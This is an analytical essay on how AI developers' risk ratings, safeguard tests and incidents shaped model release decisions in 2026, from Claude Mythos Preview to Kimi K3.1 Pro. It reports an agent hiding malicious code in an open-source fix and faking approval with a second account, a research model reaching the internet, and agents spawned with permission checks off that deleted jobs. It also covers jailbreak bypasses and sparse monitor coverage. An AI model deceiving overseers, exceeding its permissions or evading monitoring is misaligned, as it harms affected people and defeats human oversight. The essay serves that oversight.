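A year later, Anthropic held back a model that it had rated as low-risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, gives these conclusions about catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion |
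|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty, even if the model went on general release |
| Harm from a misaligned model | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Automated research | Below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

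Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Nothing in the table required Anthropic to withhold the model, and Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

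Cyberattacks are not among the main threats in that policy, so Anthropic had no formal rating or threshold for the danger that mattered most. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, finds the same gap four months later. Anthropic's August report has no chapter on cyberattacks, although they affected its misalignment rating, its monitoring and its rules on keeping customer data. Mowshowitz also finds it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threats, even if a cyberattack alone is unlikely to be catastrophic enough to qualify.

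The ratings therefore accompanied the decision to withhold Mythos Preview but did not cause it. Anthropic based the decision on evidence of what the model could do and on its own judgement that the software industry needed time to fix flaws in its products. That judgement was sensible, but because Anthropic had set no criterion for cyber risk, outsiders could not tell which result would have allowed a general release.

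The decision to restrict the model's release affected one of the ratings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which contains the full argument for the "very low" rating, leaves out harm that depends on outside use because the model was not on general release. The rating applied to a restricted model, so nobody could properly cite it as a reason to lift the restriction.

Anthropic also disclosed errors in how it had trained, monitored, evaluated and secured the model. For example, its checks had missed some faulty training environments, which the model then learned from. The company considered the errors tolerable for this model, but thought the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

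Three days after publication, Anthropic weakened a supporting claim. On 7 April it had written that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". On 10 April it changed this to a path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of misalignment it had found in Mythos Preview. The rating stayed at "very low, but higher than for previous models". That is reasonable, because the claim was about future models and not the one being rated, but a reader who followed only the ratings would have missed the change.

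### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, which was slightly more capable than Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a user asks Fable 5 about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

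Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The published evidence gives some support for this:

- Outside hackers, whom Anthropic paid to find weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.
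- In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known tricks.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

If each hour counts as an independent trial, 1,000 hours of attacks without a success is compatible, by the 3/n rule, with one success about every 330 hours. Fifty attackers could put in 1,000 hours within a week. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

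Anthropic also gave speed as a reason for the form of the release. It wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Precise filters would have taken longer to develop, so it used broad ones that sometimes block harmless questions. It expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic was able to release the model because it had better evidence about the safeguards and because it was willing to inconvenience legitimate biologists and security researchers.

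The biological evidence was less reassuring. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

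Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models acknowledges that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritising this, and rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. The written explanation is much more useful than the rating, because a reader who thinks that states are already trying to steal the weights can see which part of the argument fails.

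The system card also rated the risk from misalignment inconsistently, as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after the release. There is no sign that the difference affected what the company did, which suggests that a rating may matter little in practice.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

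In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model by that standard. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tried could write the same demonstration. This argument about marginal risk suggests that the Amazon method added little danger, but it does not rule out that a similar method could reach more dangerous abilities.

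Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic and the government had no shared rule for how serious a bypass must be before somebody withdraws a model. Anthropic is now working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft would score a jailbreak on four questions:

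1. How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

The Amazon method would probably score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. It is unclear whether this would have prevented the suspension. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so officials may have disagreed about the severity or been worried about something else. The scheme could still help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But if they simply added the answers, the total could understate a rare but severe jailbreak, as other points scores do.

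### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported this alongside the higher misalignment rating, and a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had withheld the model because it was dangerous.

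Anthropic gave Axios a more ordinary reason, saying that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release and that Model 2 was one of them. If so, there was no release decision for a risk assessment to influence. Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons, including that the model specialises in internal work, that it is too dangerous, or that its release would help competitors. There is little evidence for any of these. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points more than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capability, which Mowshowitz equates to a month's progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%, which fits the suggestion that it specialises in internal work.

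Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding, data generation and tasks that it carried out with some independence. The model had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer that reserves its most thorough assessment for public releases may do less testing on a model it never intends to release, even though staff give that model access to sensitive systems.

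### What a higher rating changed

In August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". An instance of Mythos 5, which the company had asked to review a draft of the report, reported from internal documents and messages that senior people had argued both for and against the change.

Events in July gave Anthropic good reason to be less confident. Over four days, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, which it deliberately gave internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, or about 8%, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. In the most serious case, according to ai.rud.is, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix for open-source software and used a second account to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change.

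Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again as a general model and a restricted one. In the models' system card, it kept the higher rating and described their overall hacking abilities as the strongest of any models it had released. The higher rating did not stop the next release, although it may have influenced the release conditions in ways outsiders cannot see.

The incidents themselves had clearer effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended monitoring to most of the previously unmonitored internal use of its advanced agents. The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to follow a set of precautions. Staff could learn what to fix from a description of what went wrong, but not from a change in rating from "very low" to "low".

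### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models.

A software setting meant only for internal use switched off the classifiers' blocking on these platforms, along with the record of what they would have blocked, so nothing reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people used the platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these users, often without the means to screen out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

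Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message that people had sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Contractors deliberately testing for dangerous answers | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a biological weapon would take sustained help. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could measure that by planting known harmful examples among the real conversations, as the hospital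 does with errors in its drafts.

The gap was open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. The report did not cover the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk, and Anthropic rated the relevant risk "very low". In August, Anthropic corrected that rating to "low" and concluded that it probably had more undiscovered problems of the same kind than it had thought.

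A small gap can outweigh a good safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests wherever it runs, but 2% of dangerous requests arrive by a route without a filter. The share that gets through is then:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%

That is about three times the expected 1%, and it would be higher still if attackers learned which route to use.

A numerical assessment alone would not have prevented this. Anthropic accepted the risk without checking that the filters worked on every route, and a probability estimate that assumed they ran everywhere would have been wrong for the same reason as the description "very low". A monthly count of blocked requests on each platform would have helped, because it would have repeatedly shown zero for the contractors and somebody would probably have asked why.

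The restriction on Mythos Preview also had a gap, which made "no general release" a weaker safeguard than the phrase suggests. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the filters for biological weapons. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it in April, and found that nobody had taken the weights.

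Coverage figures are also more informative than ratings when a company monitors its own models. ai.rud.is points out that one of Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2% of some internal traffic, which included the cybersecurity incidents that led to the higher misalignment rating. At that rate, the monitor would examine, on average, one in 500 events of a given kind. The blogger considers the risk labels the least interesting part of the August report and the incident descriptions the most useful, because other people can check those descriptions.

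### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot released such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The same three figures support very different descriptions:

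- Moonshot reduced the score by about a tenth.
- Moonshot doubled the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%.
- The new model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the previous one.

The last description is the most relevant to what the release added to Moonshot's earlier model. By this measure, most of the extra hacking ability remained, which nobody outside the company could have worked out from a description in words.

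But 81% is a test score, not an acceptance criterion. It does not show how much damage attackers could do, or how easily they could restore the missing skills by training the model on the material Moonshot left out. For an open-weight model, the best measure of residual risk would be its ability after a capable team had tried to restore them, since some users surely will try. Filtering the data is still sensible for such a model, because anyone who runs their own copy can switch off separate classifiers like those on Fable 5.

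Moonshot had 12 days between the release and the publication of the weights to change its mind. Serious problems with the GPT-4o update and the bypass of Fable 5 both came to light within three days of launch, but the gap in Anthropic's filters lasted 11 months. A 12-day delay can therefore catch problems that ordinary users run into quickly, but it is a poor defence against ones that nobody is looking for. It would have been far too late to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, by which time it led the open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

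The numbers made it easier for others to judge Moonshot's release, but it is unknown whether they influenced the company's decision. Moonshot may have chosen to publish the weights before it had any scores.

### The cases compared

The last column gives the most plausible reading of the public evidence.

| Case | Evidence | Decision | Reversible? | Outcome | Role of the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
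| GPT-4o update | Good test results; testers' vague unease | Release | Yes | OpenAI withdrew it within days and changed its launch rules | Probably decisive: measurements outweighed words |
| Mythos Preview | Worded ratings; tests of hacking ability | Restricted access | Yes, except for any harm already done | Some contractors gained unauthorised access | Ratings accompanied the decision; the hacking tests drove it |
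| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tests of safeguards; worded ratings | General release with filters; restricted access without | Yes | Both went offline for more than two weeks | Tests supported the release; ratings had no visible effect |
| Model 2 | Capability scores; incomplete release tests | Internal use only | Yes | Staff used it heavily | None visible: Anthropic never planned to release it |
| Missing biological filters | "Very low" rating that overlooked a route | Continued use of the models | Access, yes; anything learned, no | Anthropic restored the filters and corrected the rating | Mostly incidental: nobody had checked the safeguard |
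| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking scores with and without filtered data | Release of the weights | No | It became the leading open-weight model | Numbers helped outsiders; effect on the decision unknown |

These cases are not a fair sample. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their own mistakes, and companies that disclose less may have made worse ones. Releases cancelled after a bad assessment also leave little public record, so assessments may prevent more harm than the table shows.

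### OpenAI's pauses and the doubts of staff

In 2026 the dispute moved from release to earlier stages of model development. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

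An incident caused the September pause, rather than a score or written argument crossing an agreed line. In its November statement, OpenAI reported that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This figure is not quite comparable with the two and a half hours it needed in September, because the 35 seconds start only when a person or automatic system gives the order.

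Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

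OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Like the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, the employees were close to the models and worried about something the companies had not fully measured. Their doubts deserve more weight than the testers' because the possible harm is much greater and the employees refer to specific difficulties with containment. But "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the staff. The companies could find out through an anonymous survey of everyone who works with these models, asking how likely they think a serious accident is and what they have seen that makes them think so. The percentages would show how widespread the concern is, and the companies could investigate the reasons.

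Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but Anthropic's warning about internal models is well founded. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.
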